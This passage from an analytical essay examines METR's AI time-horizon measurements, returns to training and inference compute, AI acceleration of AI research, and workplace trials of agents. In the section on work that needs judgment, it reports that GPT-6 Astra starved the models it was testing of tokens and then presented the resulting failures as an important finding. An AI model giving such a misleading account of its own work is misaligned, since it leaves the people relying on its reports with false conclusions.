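METR's original figures for GPT-5 fit Ord's model less well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR put the 80% horizon at 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. That is still within METR's 95% confidence interval of 8 to 65 minutes, so the GPT-5 figures alone don't refute the model.

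Stronger evidence comes from data on many models. In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the rate to change during a task. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means a falling one. The estimates for AI agents were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6. A value of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon only 0.15 times as long as the 50% horizon. The value for the human professionals who attempted METR's tasks was 0.37, so their success rate fell more slowly on very long tasks.

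Part of the gap between the two horizons comes from METR's curve-fitting. METR (2026) explains that its standard curve assumes that models almost never fail very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates were about 1 hour 10 minutes and 12 hours, a ratio of 0.1. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours and the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. After a rough correction for errors in the task lengths, four different curves gave ratios between 0.17 and 0.20, well above 0.1 but still well below a third.

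The average failure rate can fall as agents work through long tasks even if the rate on each task is constant, because harder tasks tend to cause failures early and the attempts that continue tend to be on easier ones. Ord raised this possibility in his original paper, and METR's results for GPT-5 show that tasks clearly differ in difficulty for the model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks shared the same constant failure rate, GPT-5 would have a 63% chance of success on a 90-minute task, and six attempts would all succeed only about 6% of the time.

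The two explanations imply different returns to compute. If tasks simply differ in difficulty, halving the failure rate on each one still doubles the time horizon, and increasing returns require k to be above 1. If the failure rate instead falls during each task, as the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 describes, halving it at every point would make the horizon about 3.2 times as long (2^(1/0.6)), and increasing returns would require k to be above only 0.6. METR's success rates alone can't show which explanation is right, because they don't record when during a task an agent failed.

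The choice of curve matters even more when users need high reliability. For an agent with GPT-5's 50% horizon, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes, while a Weibull curve with shape 0.6 implies about 7 seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of that from METR's standard curve, although both curves fit the data about equally well.

### Returns to inference compute

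Inference compute is the compute used to run a model after training. Developers can use more of it for longer reasoning, more actions or repeated attempts, but these don't improve results equally. When Sinha and colleagues gave a Gemma 3 model several parallel attempts at each turn and took the most common answer, it improved only slightly. Using about the same number of tokens for step-by-step reasoning helped much more.

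Repeated attempts are also a poor way to complete tasks far beyond an agent's time horizon. With a constant failure rate, a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon would take about 1,000 attempts on average. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, it would take about 16, if someone could recognise the successful one. But this figure averages over easy and hard tasks, and more attempts don't help with tasks the agent always fails.

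METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 charted several agents' time horizons against the cost of running them. The curves rose steeply at first, in some cases roughly as the fifth power of spending, and later flattened. Returns to spending were thus increasing in the strict sense at first and diminishing later. GPT-5's cost, as read from the chart, was about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and about $120 on two-hour tasks, the latter close to the cost of a human engineer. Over that range, spending per task rose 25-fold while task length rose less than threefold, so the horizon grew roughly as the 0.3 power of spending. The prices for OpenAI's models were estimates, and the real costs may have been lower.

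Researchers disagree about what this means for progress. Some argue that agents reach their longest time horizons only at very high cost, so the headline trend overstates what they can do economically. Among the few models on the chart, those with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour of human work, but the correlation was weak. Others argue that longer tasks take more tokens just as they take people more hours, so returns are poor only if an agent's cost rises as a share of the human cost. A better model may do longer work for the same share.

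The chart can't settle the question because METR produced each curve by cutting off the same runs at different points. An agent that submits its work only near the end of its budget gets no credit at lower spending, so its early results look worse and its later gains look steeper. A fairer test would set the budget in advance, tune the agent to it, and compare the best result at each budget with what a person would charge for the same work.

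## What measured task lengths and real work show

METR's time horizons are easier to relate to jobs than exam scores are, and they are rising steeply. Workplace evidence is newer and harder to interpret.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, 66 of which were single steps lasting seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Most of the rest were problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. One 56-minute task was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one eight-hour task was to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

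Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h - log t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, σ is the sigmoid, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, the value of t at which the curve passes through 50%. METR then plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

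Measured task length depends heavily on who is timed. When METR tested agents on changes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A two-hour task for a contractor might therefore take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The professionals METR timed also lacked background knowledge of the tasks, so METR compares a horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time.

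### The trend and its revisions

In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models released before 2023, but the recent trend became steeper:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
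|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and by May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added harder tasks. It reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. That doubling time is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days in the January revision. The tasks and periods differ, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the doubling time kept shrinking during 2026.

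### Which numbers are reliable

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. METR's method treats each task's human time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis without these simplifications. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

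An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor moves the whole line up or down, but an error that grows with task length changes its slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, for example, those tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

The choice of statistical model also matters more as agents fail fewer of the tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

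A tenfold increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time humans take, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4, with a revised horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with about an hour. Some of the apparent speed-up around 2024 may therefore come from this uneven difficulty. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Epoch AI found that its index, which combines many benchmarks, also began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024.

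The data also don't establish the shape of the trend. METR found that an exponential curve fit the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four plausible trends fit the revised data about equally well, and their forecasts diverge strongly.

### What the trend implies about compute

METR plots horizons against release dates, so the rough estimates of k given earlier depend on how fast compute grew and how much of the progress it caused.

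If compute (C) grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months. If compute also accounts for all the growth in the task horizon, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows as C^0.86 (6/7). Returns to compute are increasing only if this exponent is above 1. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows as C^1.67 (6/3.6), which meets that condition.

Other assumptions about compute give different exponents:

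| Yearly growth in compute | Exponent, seven-month doubling | Exponent, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.08 | 2.10 |
| Fourfold | 0.86 | 1.67 |
| Twelvefold, counting better methods as extra compute | 0.48 | 0.93 |

*METR Time Horizons* cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that compute and time horizons both historically grew three- to fourfold a year. Equal growth rates imply an exponent of about 1, the boundary between diminishing and increasing returns. Even the older, slower trend could fall on either side of that boundary, depending on whether compute grew threefold or fourfold.

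The larger difficulty is that growth in compute does not explain all the growth in task length. A doubling time of 3.6 months means task length grows roughly tenfold a year. If task length rose in proportion to compute, an exponent of 1, fourfold yearly growth in compute would contribute a factor of 4 and everything else a factor of 2.5. If the exponent were only 0.15, as for reducible loss, compute would contribute a factor of 1.23 and everything else about 8. Both combinations produce the same line on METR's chart. To tell them apart, researchers would need to train models by the same methods with different amounts of compute, then test them on the same tasks with the same budget for running them.

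"Everything else" could include developers' better algorithms, higher spending on inference, and heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the speed-up to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning from a small base. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of compute and could no longer grow faster than total compute. METR's November figure shows no return to seven-month doublings so far.

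### AI's help with AI research

AI may also be speeding up the research that improves it. If so, horizons could grow faster over time even if the return to compute stayed the same.

METR found that AI might be accelerating progress at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, by a factor of about two, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

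Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson takes the finding as strong evidence for the first link. On the second link, some economists expect a shortage of compute for experiments to cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. A twofold speed-up without faster growth in compute counts against the strongest version of that view, but the shortage could still take effect later. Some of the recent speed-up also came from research becoming easier, as with reinforcement learning, rather than from AI's help. Davidson concludes that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is much less sure that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

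METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomised experiment that measured a narrower effect more cleanly. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the task was unusually easy to score, and research also involves choosing what to work on and waiting for experiments to finish.

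### Success on delegated work

Companies have begun to publish results from their own staff's work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents working unassisted had an average success rate of 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

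If every task took three hours and the failure rate were constant, the 46% success rate would imply a 50% horizon of about 2.7 hours, a tenth of the 27 hours in METR's update. The rise from 23% to 46% would mean the horizon had grown 1.9-fold. If about eight months passed between the two measurements, the doubling time would be almost nine months. If the failure rate instead fell during each task, as in the Weibull curve with shape 0.6, the doubling time would be about five months. Both are longer than METR's 3.6 months.

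The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that AI's time horizons in workplaces are far shorter than those METR measures and grow more slowly. If so, METR's trend overstates how quickly AI is becoming able to do people's jobs.

One reply is that workers choose to delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which holds down the success rate. In a September report, also part of its *Research acceleration* series, OpenAI found that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks while succeeding more often. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove the effect of this shift toward harder work, because a three-hour task delegated in November may be harder than one delegated in March.

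Another reply is that some workplace tasks are impossible, perhaps because the request is unclear or the agent lacks access to something it needs. METR excluded such tasks by checking that a person had completed each one. Including them can make horizons look shorter and their growth look slower. If, for illustration, 30% of the tasks in the three-hour example were impossible, success on the others would have risen from 33% to 66%. With a constant failure rate, that implies a horizon of about 5 hours instead of 2.7, and a doubling time of under six months instead of almost nine.

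Background knowledge could account for much of the remaining difference in length. If contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as people who know the project, METR's 27 hours equal 1.5 to 5.4 hours for an experienced employee. That range includes the rough estimate for OpenAI, although the ratio comes from a small set of changes to METR's own software. If the ratio stayed constant, it would explain shorter horizons at work but not slower growth.

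### Work that needs judgment

Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' tasks, including graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standard it applies to staff. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met that standard.

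The mistakes were often errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

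A score of 65% may overstate how much of the work AI can do, since the requirements it met may have been the easier ones and a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. The employer saves much more when a model's work becomes good enough to use without checking, so steady progress on the requirements could suddenly change how people use the model. This has already happened with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt, so Epoch partly automated that step and removed the task from its test. Removing tasks that models have mastered also makes the average score understate progress.

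METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which helps explain why models are further ahead on METR's main tasks. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that agents did worse on messier tasks but improved at similar rates on messy and tidy ones. The newer judgment tasks don't yet have a doubling time, so they can't confirm this pattern.

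### No scale with equal units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about the size or speed of AI progress need a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as with degrees of temperature. No such scale exists for capability, and better workplace data would not provide one. Loss, benchmark scores and time horizons all measure something related to capability, but the same gain on any of them could reflect a larger improvement in some parts of the range than in others.

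The same measurements can imply increasing or diminishing returns to compute, depending on the scale used for ability. If the horizon grows as C^1.67 and ability is measured in hours of task length, each extra unit of compute adds more than the last, so returns increase. If ability is instead the number of times the horizon has doubled, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same 5.5 doublings, so each extra unit adds less than the last and returns diminish.

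Fithian's result makes it hard to defend either unit as the natural one, since some doublings were much easier for AI than others. Lewis's objection is weaker when the question is about something people already count, such as the cost of a finished project. A time horizon isn't enough to answer that question, because an agent whose horizon has doubled doesn't necessarily do twice as much useful work.
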